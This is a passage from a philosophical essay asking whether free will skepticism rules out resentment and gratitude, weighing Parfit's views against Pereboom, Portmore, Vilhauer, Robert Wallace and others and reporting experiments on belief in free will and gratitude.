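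However, McKenna regards this claim about desert as an addition to his theory. Vicens (2022), in *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too*, quotes him as saying that the conversational theory needs further moral support, but that the support needn't come from basic desert. So Parfit could accept the conversational theory and reject the claim about desert. Clarke also points out that when blame does no harm, as sometimes happens, it's unclear whether McKenna can say that the wrongdoer deserved it. If Dana is thick-skinned and has plenty of other friends, Omar's reproach may not harm her, but it doesn't seem any less appropriate.

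In T. M. Scanlon's theory, blame doesn't require anger. On his view, Omar blames Dana if he changes his relationship with her because of what her lie showed about her attitude towards him. He might stop trusting her and become less ready to be her friend. Parfit similarly allowed that we may stop liking wrongdoers and have nothing to do with them.

Clarke's description of this sort of unemotional blame includes no longer taking pleasure in the person's successes, which is in some tension with Parfit's view that Omar should go on wishing Dana well. But friends normally care about each other's successes far more than strangers do. If Omar goes back to treating Dana as a stranger, he won't celebrate her promotion, though he can still hope that she doesn't get ill or lose her home. In Parfit's view, he would go wrong only if he cared less about her than about someone he had never met.

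Angela Smith objects that Scanlon leaves out the special force of blame, and Vicens agrees. People can drift apart or lose trust without any blame. Scanlon's account seems to describe what Omar may do once his resentment has cooled, and is less plausible as a description of the resentment itself.

Scanlon also distinguishes two parts of punishment, much as Parfit distinguishes dispraise from suffering. He thinks a criminal can deserve condemnation simply because of what his actions show about him, but can't deserve the hard treatment, such as prison, that usually goes with it. Unlike Parfit, he thinks no one could deserve hard treatment even if people had the strongest kind of free will, so his objection doesn't depend on the impossibility of ultimate sourcehood.

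### Moral protest

Pereboom thinks we should replace most of our anger with a "stance of moral protest". In *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021) he argues that moral anger typically presupposes basic desert, so anger would tend to fade if people stopped believing in basic desert. Someone who takes the stance of moral protest opposes a person for having acted wrongly, or for being disposed to, and may confront her about it. Pereboom's models for this stance are Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

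Pereboom takes much of this from Smith, who thinks to blame someone is to protest against the moral claim implicit in what she did and to seek acknowledgment from her or from other people. But Pereboom distinguishes protest from resentment by its aims, which lie in the future. Omar would confront Dana to protect himself and others, to change how she treats people, and perhaps to make peace with her. He would also be defending his integrity as her victim. Forgiving her later would mean giving up the protest, since he would have no anger to overcome.

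Pereboom recognises that protest may sometimes be too mild. If Dana were about to spread a lie about another colleague, and Omar would risk his new job by stepping in, he might need a strong feeling to do it. Pereboom calls this a "measured aggressive stance". Omar would see Dana as wrongly threatening someone, without assuming that she deserves pain.

Hieronymi objects that her anger at the man who disparages women can't be protest in Pereboom's sense, because it has no aims. Suppose Dana emigrates and Omar will never hear from her again. Protesting would achieve little beyond whatever it does for Omar himself, but it isn't obvious that he has less reason to be angry. Pereboom accepts that people can be angry without believing in basic desert, but he recommends against anger because he thinks it tends to make things worse. Hieronymi replies that if anger does harm by making people defensive,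 we could instead teach them to be less defensive.

Pereboom and Parfit disagree less than they seem to. Parfit keeps indignation because he thinks it needn't involve a belief that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. Pereboom says only that indignation usually involves this belief, and that it's usually unhelpful when it doesn't.

Pereboom justifies protest by its results, but Leigh Vicens argues that wrongdoers can basically deserve it, even if nobody has free will. The definition of basic desert already excludes good effects and agreements, and Vicens adds that we must also set aside facts about the person responding, which leaves only facts about the wrongdoer and the wrong. A wife who is always making her husband late shouldn't scold him for making her late once, but her own lateness doesn't affect what he deserves.

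Vicens then argues that protest can be appropriate because of these facts alone. She draws on Robert Adams, who discusses Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who conspired against Hitler. Bonhoeffer once gave the Nazi salute, apparently because refusing would have endangered the conspiracy. Adams asks us to imagine that he had silently refused. He thinks this would have been admirable as a way of being against what one hates, even though it would have been dangerous and achieved nothing. Similarly, if someone's actions reveal a deep prejudice against an ethnic group, it seems appropriate to take a stand against her actions and attitudes, whether or not she could have avoided them and whether or not the protest will change her.

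Vicens also changes Caruso and Morris's story of the all-knowing judge. Her judge reveals to people the evil in what they did, condemns it, and then reforms everybody, and they live in harmony without further punishment. Vicens finds this appropriate even if none of them acted freely, though she still thinks only people with free will could deserve suffering as payback.

Vicens considers the objection that she has only renamed what skeptics already accept. She answers that her ground for treating people in a certain way is new, and that it depends neither on good effects nor on the wrongdoer's control over her act. This seems to be a real difference from Pereboom, because it would justify Omar's protest even after Dana had emigrated.

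Vicens's distinction between protest and payback also helps Parfit, who said that we can deserve dispraise but not suffering, and needed to explain why self-creation matters only for deserving suffering. Following Vicens, he could say that dispraise responds only to the indifference that Dana's lie revealed. But when the judge shows people the evil in what they did, he will presumably hurt them, and this is protest rather than payback only if he doesn't hurt them for its own sake.

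### Guilt and grief

Nayfeld thinks that Parfit can't separate deserving blame from deserving the pain it causes. He imagines a community that regards every bad mark and reproach as undeserved and responds to each with indignation, and he asks why anyone would want such a "tyranny of benevolence".

The comparison with a student who deserves a bad mark only partly answers Nayfeld. The student's misery is an effect of the mark, and another student might get the same mark and not mind. Guilt is different because, as Portmore writes, "if it isn't painful, it isn't guilt". He shows that many philosophers who otherwise disagree about blame, including Pereboom, accept this. So if Omar wants Dana to feel guilty, he wants her to have a painful experience, and he can't call the pain a side effect.

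Parfit anticipated this in the passage on The Secular Frontier. He compared our reasons for wanting wrongdoers to understand what they did with our reasons for wanting people to grieve when someone they love has died. If a man's wife dies and he goes cheerfully back to work the next morning, his friends will be troubled. They want him to grieve because they want him to see what he has lost, and he can't do that without suffering. But they don't want him to be in pain, and it would be bizarre to say that he deserves it. In the same way, Omar can want Dana to see what she did to him.

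Leo Zaibert, a defender of retributivism, uses this comparison to argue against Parfit. He points out that grief and remorse are both forms of suffering, and that he and Parfit agree that someone who doesn't mourn his loved ones is callously indifferent. Zaibert would say the same of a driver who felt nothing after killing someone through no fault of his own. So Parfit already accepts that a person can suffer appropriately. Zaibert himself thinks that deserved suffering has value in itself. Lee (2019) reports in *Rethinking Punishment* that Zaibert thinks desert "gives a certain order" to the whole of which it is part, and that this makes the whole valuable.

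Zaibert's examples show that we can sometimes have reason to want something painful for its own sake, but not that anyone deserves to suffer. The widower and the driver have done nothing wrong, so if their suffering is appropriate, it must be for some reason other than desert. Parfit can say that the same reason applies to Dana.

He can also say that their pain is bad. Portmore, though he rejects Parfit's conclusion, takes this view of his own grief for his mother. He thinks it's good that he fully appreciates the loss but bad that he has to suffer to do so. He considers it fortunate that most people's grief fades within weeks or months, because the appreciation doesn't make up for the pain.

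But Portmore thinks that the widower wrongs no one, not even his wife, if he fails to grieve, whereas Dana wrongs Omar if she feels no guilt. On Portmore's view, wrongdoers owe it to their victims to hold themselves accountable and to appreciate what they have done, and they can do this only by feeling guilty. It would be unfair if Omar alone felt the full weight of the lie. Wrongdoers also owe their victims the regard they failed to show, and a wrongdoer who says sorry without feeling anything hasn't shown it. This explains why Dana's cheerful letter is insulting, which the comparison with grief doesn't.

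Portmore concludes from this that the blameworthy deserve to feel guilt. Feeling guilt is a kind of suffering, so he thinks they deserve to suffer, but only in this way, not through loneliness or physical pain.

Portmore supports the argument with an example of two drivers. Blane knows that his brakes are faulty and is too lazy to have them fixed. Inocencia's brakes have a flaw that nobody could have detected. Each kills a pedestrian. Critics of deserved guilt usually ask whether a world in which Blane feels guilty is better than one in which nobody does. Portmore thinks this is the wrong comparison, because Blane's guilt might be just and still, on balance, make things worse by adding pain. He thinks we should ask whether it's better for Blane to feel guilty than for Inocencia to, if all the consequences are the same, and he finds it clear that it is. He thinks this isn't merely because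 Blane's guilt is accurate, since fear of a terrorist is also more accurate than fear of a harmless person but, in his view, no more just.

The contrast with fear is doubtful. A gentle man whom strangers fear because of his looks may well think they do him an injustice, but Portmore wouldn't infer from this that terrorists deserve to be feared. Perhaps his test shows only that it's unfair for innocent people to bear what belongs to the guilty. Parfit can agree with that and still deny that Blane deserves to suffer. Portmore also mentions the possibility that Blane has only lost his right not to feel guilty, though he considers desert the simpler explanation.

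Clarke also objects that Portmore elsewhere calls it morally problematic to take a pill to get rid of one's guilt. Portmore therefore seems to care about the comparison he rejects, between a wrongdoer who feels guilty and the same wrongdoer without guilt. Clarke accepts that comparison. He thinks it's better as a matter of justice if the wrongdoer feels the guilt she deserves, but also bad in another respect, because guilt hurts.

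Clarke agrees with Portmore that wrongdoers can deserve guilt, but he thinks it may be misleading to say that they deserve pain, because they deserve remorse. An Olympic champion deserves a gold medal, which is a piece of metal, but it would be odd to say that she deserves a piece of metal. Clarke also distinguishes the state of feeling guilty from the act of inflicting guilt, so Dana can deserve to feel guilty without deserving to have anyone make her feel that way.

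Pereboom thinks this distinction fails. He accepts that pained remorse can be morally fitting, but he denies that anyone deserves it, because desert would give other people some permission to impose the pain for its own sake. Dana Nelkin imagines someone who can make a wrongdoer feel guilty just by looking at her. The wrongdoer has already reformed, and her relationships are either fully repaired or beyond repair, so the look would achieve nothing except guilt. Nelkin thinks it would not be a mistake to withhold the look.

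Clarke can accept this, since he thinks the reasons against causing pain may often outweigh the reason that desert provides. Portmore thinks Nelkin's case is misleading because the person with the power isn't the victim. He would say that if Omar had the power, Omar would have some reason to use it on Dana, since she owes him her guilt.

Portmore also worries about ordinary expressions of resentment, which are often meant to make someone feel guilty. He thinks that deliberately causing this pain is to some extent wrong unless the person deserves it. The comparison with grief suggests an answer for Parfit. Someone has to tell the widower that his wife has died, knowing that the news will hurt him badly, and nobody thinks that he must deserve that pain. Omar can likewise be justified in telling Dana exactly how her lie harmed him. But a person who brings news of a death chooses her words to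 avoid causing needless pain, and Parfit would have to ask the same of Omar.

None of this requires Dana to have made herself envious. Portmore notes that someone can deserve trust for being trustworthy without being responsible for that trait, and suggests that a person might deserve to feel guilty for an act that earlier causes determined. If Dana deserves guilt only in the sense that she owes it to Omar, Parfit could accept nearly everything Portmore says, because he already thinks she wronged Omar. He would still reject the words "deserves to suffer", but he mainly wanted to deny that a wrongdoer's pain matters less than other people's, and Portmore's argument doesn't assume that it does.

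The table shows what each account would require Omar to give up if Dana acted wrongly but Parfit is right that no one can deserve to suffer or to be less happy.

| Account | What Omar feels, thinks or does | What Parfit's premises rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn good will (P. F. Strawson) | He cares less about Dana's welfare and is willing to have her suffer | Resentment itself |
| Desire for guilt (Rosen) | He wants her to feel bad about the lie | Wanting the pain for its own sake, but not wanting her to understand |
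| Violated demand (Wallace) | He is angry because he believes she violated a demand | Nothing |
| Reaction to disrespect (Hieronymi) | He registers how little he mattered to her | Nothing |
| Message or conversation (Macnamara, McKenna) | He calls on her to acknowledge what she did | Only McKenna's added claim that it is good to harm her by blaming her |
| Revised relationship (Scanlon) | He withdraws trust and friendship | Caring less about her than about a stranger |
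| Protest (Pereboom, Vicens) | He takes a stand against her and what she did | Nothing |
| Deserved guilt (Clarke, Portmore) | He thinks she deserves to feel guilty | The claim that she deserves to suffer, but not the claim that she owes him guilt |

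## Whether the skepticism extends to gratitude

On most accounts of resentment, Omar can give up wanting Dana to suffer and still resent her. But the facts that made him wonder about Dana are also true of Mei. If Dana's spite can't count against her because she didn't choose it, it's hard to see how Mei's unchosen kindness can count in her favour.

### The parity argument

Put as an argument for treating the two women alike, the worry runs:

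1. Dana can't deserve resentment, because she isn't responsible for the character that led her to lie.
2. Mei isn't responsible for the character that led her to help.
3. No other difference between them affects what they can deserve.
4. So Mei can't deserve gratitude.

Galen Strawson thinks nobody has true moral responsibility, and he would accept that this skepticism extends to gratitude. Chappell, on Philosophy, et cetera, treats the loss of gratitude as a further drawback of Parfit's view. Nayfeld accuses Parfit of inconsistency for trying to avoid this loss. He illustrates Parfit's position with someone who deserves our gratitude for doing us a service, and a child who deserves congratulation for working well at school. Nayfeld argues that neither made herself helpful or hard-working, so if determinism stops people from deserving to suffer, it must also stop them from deserving gratitude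 or congratulation.

Parfit can reply that the argument pairs the wrong things. He said that Dana couldn't deserve to suffer or to be less happy, and the matching claim is that Mei can't deserve to be happier. The counterpart of gratitude is indignation, which he kept, so he can consistently keep both. Nayfeld's charge has more force against Parfit's remark that some people are less happy than they deserve.

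This shows only that Parfit treated Dana and Mei alike. He still has to explain why people must be responsible for their characters to deserve suffering, but not to deserve thanks or dispraise. To see whether he can, we need to know more about what gratitude involves.

### What Omar feels and what he owes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four parts of being grateful to someone. If Omar is grateful to Mei for helping him, he believes that she did it because she cared about him. He feels warmly towards her and wants her life to go well. He tends to tell her so, and he is ready to help if she is ever in trouble. If he formed no view of Mei, he would only be glad that she helped.

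Several things unrelated to the origin of Mei's kindness could spoil his reason for gratitude. Someone might have forced her to help at gunpoint. She might have helped in order to demand a favour later, in which case some philosophers would say she was making him a loan. Or she might afterwards have used her help to make him feel guilty until he obeyed her.

It may seem that Mei also has to do more than she is obligated to. Robert Wallace (not R. Jay Wallace, who connects resentment with demands) gives a comic example in *A Puzzle Concerning Gratitude and Accountability*. A man comes home from work and cooks dinner, and his partner tells him how grateful she is that he didn't murder her. Nobody owes thanks for that, and many philosophers hold that we owe gratitude only to people who give us more than they owe us.

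Segal (2025) disagrees in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed*. In one of his cases, a shopper trips and drops some cans, and the woman behind him in the queue, who is holding a single item, picks them up. He could fairly have resented her for just standing there, so she owed him this help, but he still owes her thanks. Segal thinks that some duties, such as helping people in need or apologising, require us to show good will by taking another person's aims as our own, and that good will calls for gratitude whether or not it goes beyond our duty. The man who didn't murder his partner showed her no such good will. Perhaps Mei, as Omar's friend, owed him an evening or two. If Segal is right, Omar can thank her without first working out how many of the three evenings went beyond what she owed him.

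In *Moral Gratitude* (2024), Eskens argues that third parties can fittingly feel grateful to someone else's benefactor, because benefactors respond to values we all have reason to care about. A former colleague of Omar's might be grateful to Mei on his behalf, just as Mei is indignant with Dana on his behalf. The colleague has received nothing, so gratitude can't simply be a way of returning a benefit.

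How closely we tie Omar's gratitude to what Mei did matters for the parity argument. Telech (2026), in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, calls an emotion fitting if it accurately appraises what it is about. Fear of a wolf is fitting if the wolf is dangerous, and gratitude is fitting if someone benefited us out of good will. A fitting emotion needn't be obligatory, since nobody does wrong by staying calm near a dangerous wolf.

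Segal makes the stronger claim that people owe gratitude, so that they wrong a benefactor by showing none. Suppose a man heroically saved a stranger's life. Years later the stranger, who now owns a growing business, plans to open a shop that would ruin the rescuer's small one, although another site would be almost as profitable. If the rescuer asks him to choose the other site and he refuses, the rescuer can fairly resent him. Likewise, if Mei lost her own job and Omar couldn't be bothered to read one application, she would have a complaint against him.

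Hartman (2022), in *Gratitude to God for Our Own Moral Goodness*, goes further and holds that if Omar owes Mei gratitude, she deserves it. The parity argument is directly about desert, so it threatens the claims that Omar's gratitude is fitting, or that he owes it, only if those claims depend on Mei's deserving it.

### Thanks that do no harm

Blame can hurt Dana, while thanks will probably please Mei, and step 3 doesn't account for this difference. Vilhauer (2015) argues in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* that the difference matters even if praise and blame require the same freedom, because we need stronger grounds for harming people than for benefiting them.

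Vilhauer imagines that neuroscientists put a device into Skip's brain against his will. It may cause him to do something terrible, and if it does, it bypasses his reasoning so smoothly that even he cannot tell. Skip then commits a gruesome murder. Other scientists remove the device, but nobody can discover whether it had operated. Vilhauer thinks it would be wrong to make Skip suffer for the murder even if we knew there was a 99 per cent chance that the device had done nothing.

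Pip has a similar device that may cause him to do something heroic, and he rescues a man from a shark. Vilhauer thinks we may praise Pip even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that he acted on his own, because Pip deserves the benefit of the doubt and the praise harms nobody.

So seriously harmful blame is justified only if we can't reasonably doubt that the person acted freely, and harmless praise is justified as long as we can reasonably doubt that he didn't. Vilhauer then applies these standards to ordinary adults. He argues that anyone who thinks debating free will can bring us nearer the truth must regard the objections on both sides as reasonable, so we can reasonably doubt both that ordinary people act freely and that they don't. If so, nobody should inflict seriously harmful blame on Dana, and Omar may thank Mei. Vilhauer thinks that believers and skeptics can both accept this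 without changing their minds about free will.

This is an uncomfortable basis for gratitude, though, because Omar's thanks would depend on some chance that the skeptics are wrong. Vilhauer accepts that nobody could sincerely praise Pip while knowing that the device had operated, and he says that if Pip knew the odds were poor, Pip could still *hope* that the courage was his own. People don't usually thank a friend while only hoping that the act was the friend's own. Galen Strawson, who thinks he can prove ultimate responsibility impossible, would apparently have to withhold even this kind of thanks.

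Vilhauer's principle also permits Omar to thank Mei but does not oblige him to. Vilhauer says that, as far as his argument goes, we might be entitled to reserve praise for people who have undeniably acted freely in doing truly great deeds. If Omar adopted that policy, he would never thank Mei, and most of us would think he had treated her badly.

### Whether praise needs less freedom than blame

According to Vilhauer, Susan Wolf and Nelkin think that people can be blameworthy only if they had alternatives, but can be praiseworthy even if they had none.

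This fits how people talk. If Omar asks Mei why she gave up her evenings and she says she couldn't just leave him like that, he won't think less of what she did. But if Dana really couldn't have kept quiet, that sounds like an excuse. One reason for the contrast is that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has shown that she can, whereas a wrongdoer may have lacked the ability to recognise those reasons or act on them.

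Vilhauer suggests that we may not need this theory. If we are more cautious about blame simply because it is harmful, we can explain the contrast without supposing that praise requires a different freedom. But praise can also disadvantage someone. Suppose another friend also helped Omar, and he can recommend only one of them for a vacancy. It still seems irrelevant whether Mei could have brought herself to ignore him. So the harmlessness of praise may not fully explain the contrast, and Wolf and Nelkin may be right that the ability to do otherwise matters less to praise than to blame.

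But this wouldn't help Parfit much. He thinks Dana could have kept quiet in the only sense that matters to wrongness, so she had the alternatives that blame requires. If determinism instead takes alternatives away, the theory implies that Omar may be grateful to Mei but shouldn't blame Dana at all.

Ultimate sourcehood requires an agent to have made the character she acts from, whether or not she could have acted otherwise. Galen Strawson would say that if Mei couldn't ignore Omar, this was because of a character she hadn't made, so she can't be truly responsible for helping him. Wolf and Nelkin can deny that she needs to have made her character, but their claim about alternatives doesn't support that denial. They also need some condition on where a good act comes from, since Pip earns no praise if the device did all his reasoning.

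### Good will, whatever its source

Omar's gratitude may involve no assumption about how Mei came to be kind. He believes she helped him because she cared about him. A complete account of her genes and upbringing would explain why she cared without giving him any reason to doubt that she did. So his gratitude is fitting in Telech's sense, just as fear of a wolf is fitting even though the wolf did not make itself dangerous.

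Skeptics will answer that gratitude isn't like fear, because being grateful to people involves giving them credit. Cases where we are grateful for things a benefactor didn't control can help us see whether this credit requires control over the sources of one's kindness.

Telech describes a boy whose aunt gives him a flute. He thanks her and then forgets about it for years. At seventeen he sees a film of *The Magic Flute*, tries the instrument and discovers a talent for it. By his mid-thirties he is famous and much more grateful to his aunt than he was as a child, although he knows that she was no kinder than he thought at the time. Telech argues that gratitude can fittingly grow in this way if the later benefit fulfils the hopes with which the benefactor acted. The aunt controlled neither his talent nor the film. If gratitude can depend on luck in the results of her kindness, it would be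 surprising if luck in the origins of that kindness made gratitude inappropriate.

A skeptic could say that we are wrong to be grateful for lucky results, just as we are wrong to resent a careless driver more when he happens to hit someone. But the claim about gratitude would need a separate argument.

Many religious believers thank God even though they think God's character makes it impossible for God to do anything but what is best. Hartman argues that no mainstream account of moral responsibility rules out such gratitude. If God deserves thanks for goodness that God never chose, perhaps Mei does too. The comparison is imperfect because believers don't usually think that anything outside God produced God's character, whereas other people had a large part in producing Mei's.

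Hartman also gives the best objection to resting gratitude on good will alone. He argues that we owe someone gratitude for a benefit only if she is morally responsible for providing it. Suppose Jill benefits Jack without knowing it, or because someone is holding a gun to her head. Jack may be glad that she did it, as a father may be glad that his baby slept through the night, but he doesn't owe her gratitude.

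In those two cases Jill shows Jack no good will, so they aren't counterexamples. In a third case, neuroscientists implant powerful new values and desires in her, and as a result she intentionally and voluntarily helps Jack, which she had been reluctant to do. She does seem to want to help him, but Hartman still thinks Jack owes her nothing. His general reason is that owing someone gratitude means giving her credit, and a person who isn't responsible for an act is not its source in a way that makes it to her credit.

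The third case is close to Professor Plum's, and many people will agree with Hartman about it. But we can vary it as Pereboom varied Plum's. Suppose Mei's parents set out to make her generous, starting before she could resist, by reading her the right stories, praising her for sharing and taking her along to visit lonely neighbours. This matches the story in which a community trains Plum to be selfish. People who hesitate to blame Plum in that story rarely hesitate to thank a woman whose parents raised her to be kind. Omar might want to thank Mei's parents too, but he would be no less grateful to her. By contrast, when we learn that someone's parents made her cruel, we often shift some of the blame to them.

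Perhaps we accept good upbringings so readily only because thanking people does no harm, so we never bother to look into their pasts. Even so, Hartman requires only that the benefactor be morally responsible, not self-created. Parfit thought that we are morally responsible, though not in a way that could make us deserve to suffer, so he can accept Hartman's requirement and hold that Mei meets it. Galen Strawson could say that she meets it in the sense of responsibility that compatibilists describe.

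Hartman may also tie gratitude too closely to credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher McConnell in which a teacher requires a student to volunteer for a charity of her choice. The student's choice is neither praiseworthy nor beyond her duty, but the charity she picks still seems to owe her gratitude.

This makes it easier to see how Omar could owe Mei gratitude without her deserving it in a demanding sense. If she had lent him fifty pounds, he would owe her the money however she came to be a person who lends money to friends. Her help was a gift, and she gave up her evenings without expecting anything back, but on Segal's account Omar's duty likewise arises from what she did for him and the good will she did it with. He owes gratitude to her in particular, just as Dana owes an apology to Omar in particular, and neither duty requires anyone to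 have created her own character.

### Keeping the thanks and dropping the desert

Nick, the commenter on the blog Philosophy, et cetera who invented the example of Sam's headache, defended Parfit differently. He argued that Parfit need not deny that thanking people for good deeds makes sense, because thanking them can be appropriate even if their virtue doesn't make them "intrinsically thank-worthy". Nick didn't say what makes it appropriate.

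If thanks are justified because they encourage people to be helpful, they have little to do with gratitude. Telech explains why with a demon who threatens to torture innocent people unless we admire him. We would have an excellent reason to try to admire the demon, but his threat wouldn't make him any more admirable. Similarly, the usefulness of being grateful to Mei doesn't show that gratitude fits what she did. If Omar thanked her only so that she would help again, his thanks wouldn't express gratitude.

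With this defence, Parfit would also have to give up his claim that people can deserve gratitude. Nayfeld points out that Parfit always used "deserve" to mean that a person is intrinsically worthy of being treated in a certain way, never that the treatment would be useful. If Nick instead means that thanks are appropriate because they fit Mei's good will, that is a good reply, but then her kindness does make her worthy of thanks in an ordinary sense.

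Pereboom thinks that gratitude, as people ordinarily feel it, may involve the belief that the benefactor deserves praise in the basic sense, and he rejects that belief. But he wants to keep thankfulness and joy. The skeptic, he writes, can accept "being joyful and expressing joy when others are considerate or generous" (quoted in *A Puzzle Concerning Gratitude and Accountability*). This is part of his wider case that life without basic desert would be no disaster and might be better in some respects, a view the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* calls optimistic skepticism.

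On Pereboom's view, Omar can be delighted with what Mei did, tell her so, wish her well and resolve to help her when she needs it. He only has to stop thinking that she basically deserves his praise. That loss looks small, since Omar might find it hard to say whether the thought had ever been part of what he felt.

It would be larger if Omar could only be joyful *that* Mei helped him, as he might be when reading about a stranger's generosity in the newspaper. But Pereboom's words allow for more, since Omar's joy is about Mei's consideration for him and he expresses that joy to her. Whether this amounts to being grateful to her depends on whether addressing her in this way already involves holding her responsible in a sense that Pereboom denies.

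### Whether thanks hold anyone to account

Robert Wallace thinks the skepticism may extend to gratitude. His argument in *A Puzzle Concerning Gratitude and Accountability* starts from the fact that we demand nothing when we thank someone, unlike when we express resentment. Suppose Sara helps her friend Jorge move to a new flat, and he thanks her with beer and her favourite pizza. It would be very strange if he then demanded that she tell him exactly what had happened. If holding people accountable means confronting them with demands, Jorge isn't holding Sara accountable.

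R. Jay Wallace accepts this and leaves gratitude out of accountability. He thinks only beliefs about violated obligations give rise to the reactive attitudes, while gratitude responds to the value of kindness. On this view, Pereboom could deny that people are accountable and keep gratitude without further explanation. Robert Wallace finds the division arbitrary, since gratitude and resentment both respond to the quality of a person's will. He also endorses Paul Russell's objection that R. Jay Wallace seems committed to saying that nobody could be responsible under a morality without obligations.

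Macnamara and Telech treat gratitude as part of accountability and deny that accountability always involves demands. Macnamara thinks that thanks, like reproaches, call for a response. On this view, Dana should feel guilty and apologise, and Mei should feel pleased with herself and say "You're welcome". Telech thinks praise invites the person who did a good deed to join in valuing it and, in doing so, to accept credit for it. He writes in *In Praise of Praise* (2018) that we hold people up to ideals in a spirit of hope when we praise them, and hold them to demands when we blame them. He thinks people can deserve to be addressed in either way.

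Gratitude is a less comfortable case for the skeptic than resentment. If Omar, in thanking Mei, invites her to take credit, and the Basic Argument has convinced her, it seems she should politely decline, as Einstein did when he claimed credit for nothing.

Robert Wallace's objection to Macnamara and Telech happens to help Mei. People often answer thanks with "no worries" or "de nada", and nobody feels that the thanks have failed. Nobody waits for a you're-welcome card after sending a thank-you card. Blame, however, should give the person blamed a chance to answer. In one of Wallace's examples, Frank blames Alicia badly because he swears at her for arriving late to study and storms off before she can tell him that she was in an accident. So Mei can take in Omar's thanks, tell him it was nothing, and remain a skeptic about credit.

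Robert Wallace's own solution is that Omar holds Mei accountable by engaging with her as someone who cares about other people's feelings and attitudes. We engage with people in the same way when we resent them, and making demands is only one way to do so. When Omar thanks Mei, he not only judges that she is generous but also returns her concern for him.

Robert Wallace concludes that skeptics may not be able to keep as many emotions as they thought. If the gratitude that matters to us involves holding people accountable, Pereboom can't reject accountability and keep that gratitude. Some joy would survive, but Wallace thinks it starts to look "very thinned out" without this kind of engagement. He leaves it to skeptics to show that the emotions they keep don't involve holding people accountable, and he doubts they can.

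Robert Wallace is right that Omar would miss something if he could only be pleased about what happened, but it isn't clear that skepticism has this result. Pereboom denies that people have the control that basic desert requires, but not that Mei cared how Omar felt and helped him for that reason. This can be true even if her character was as inevitable as her height. Wallace deliberately takes no position on what abilities a person needs to have this concern. His conclusion follows only if Mei needs the control that skeptics say she lacks, and he gives no argument for that.

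His account does create a different difficulty for Pereboom. If Omar can engage with Mei in this way whether or not she has basic desert, he can engage with Dana in the same way, because she too can care about other people's feelings. Pereboom then can't object to resentment merely because it involves holding her accountable in this sense. He has to rely on his other claims, that anger usually involves a belief in basic desert and usually does harm.

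### Resentment on the same terms

The parity argument can therefore be reversed. If Omar's gratitude to Mei can be justified even though she didn't make herself kind, the same reasons may justify his resentment of Dana.

The point about harm helps Omar only a little. Vilhauer suggests that the standard of justification rises with the harm. If Omar says nothing and treats Dana civilly, his anger hardly harms her, and he needs only modest grounds for it. He would need better grounds for a reproach that ruins her week, and grounds beyond reasonable doubt for a campaign to make her unemployable. But people who resent someone usually want her to know it and feel guilty. Thanking someone carries no such risk, so the point about harm protects gratitude much better than it protects resentment.

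The point about good will applies almost completely to resentment too. Dana's lie showed that Omar's livelihood mattered less to her than a promotion. That is true however she came to be like this, so if gratitude fits Mei's good will, anger fits Dana's disregard. Someone who accepts this reason for gratitude can't consistently cite Dana's lack of ultimate sourcehood to rule out resentment that includes no wish for her to suffer.

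The two feelings still differ. Omar owes Mei gratitude, but he doesn't owe Dana resentment, and she would hardly complain if he got over it. Dana might also say that it's unfair to be angry with her for a character she never chose, while Mei is unlikely to call Omar's thanks unfair. A defender of resentment has to answer Dana's complaint. The comparison with grief gives one answer, since Omar may have good reason to tell Dana something even if understanding it will hurt her.

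Omar's gratitude also includes more good will towards Mei than he has towards most people, since he especially wants her life to go well. If her kindness gives him a reason to care more about her, Dana's spite may seem to give him a reason to care less about Dana. This would bring back the ill will that Parfit wanted to exclude, which is a harder problem for Parfit than Nayfeld's objection about deserving thanks.

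Parfit could answer by drawing on Vilhauer, who thinks that people deserve some things, including respect and the benefit of the doubt, merely because they are people. Suppose that they deserve ordinary good wishes too. Omar then takes nothing away from anybody else when he becomes especially fond of Mei, as he might of any friend, but when he stops caring whether Dana is well or ill, he withdraws something that she had a claim to before she did anything, good or bad. If he can recommend only one of them for a job, he may choose Mei. Dana will lose by this, but no more than a stranger would have in her place.

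## Evidence from psychology and from personal relationships

Pereboom thinks that anger usually involves a belief in basic desert, and Robert Wallace doubts that much of gratitude would remain without accountability. P. F. Strawson thought that people couldn't give up such attitudes even if they had a reason to. These are partly claims about human psychology. Psychologists have tested whether people become less grateful when they doubt free will, and philosophers have argued about whether people could still be friends if they gave up the reactive attitudes.

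### Weakening people's belief in free will

MacKenzie, Vohs and Baumeister (2014), in *You Didn't Have to Do That*, start from the idea that we feel grateful because we recognise that the other person might not have helped. This idea doesn't obviously fit Mei, who might say that she couldn't just leave Omar like that. But if gratitude generally depends on this recognition, people who doubt free will should be less grateful.

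In the first survey, 91 Americans recruited online reported how strongly they believed in free will and how grateful they tended to be. The correlation was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a repeat of the survey with 59 people, it was 0.39. Belief in free will statistically accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in gratitude in the first survey and 15 per cent in the second.

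The same questionnaire measured belief in scientific determinism, the view that genes, environment and the laws of nature determine what people do. Belief in determinism had correlations with gratitude of −0.15 and −0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. This matters because skeptics argue from these causes. The statements about free will were more like "People have complete control over the decisions they make", which someone might agree with simply because she feels in charge of her life. *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being* reports that a sense of personal control confounds the link between belief in free will and well-being. It might also confound the link between belief in free will and gratitude.

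An experiment can avoid this problem by changing people's beliefs. MacKenzie and colleagues gave 50 students ten sentences to restate in their own words. One group's sentences denied free will ("Science has demonstrated that free will is an illusion"), another's defended it, and a third's were about topics such as oceans. The students then described three events for which they were grateful to someone, and rated their gratitude for each on a scale from 1 to 11. For the first event, the group whose sentences denied free will averaged 7.1, and the other two groups both averaged 8.9. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant for the second event, and there was no gap for the third.

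The next experiment used a real favour. After reading and summarising an essay for or against free will, 42 students were told to write two pages about the previous day without using any word that contained an A or an N. A second experimenter then told them they needn't do it, because she could find other people. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students who had read the essay against free will rated their gratitude at 6.0 on average, while the others rated theirs at 7.4. The two groups were equally happy to escape the task, and they agreed about how valuable the favour was and how much trouble it had been for the experimenter. So reading the essay against free will seems to have made students less grateful to the experimenter, but no less glad to escape the task.

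Participants who had read material against free will also thought the experimenter was less sincere in wanting to help, rating her 2.8 out of 9, compared with 4.3 from the others. When MacKenzie and colleagues controlled for this rating, the difference in gratitude was no longer statistically significant.

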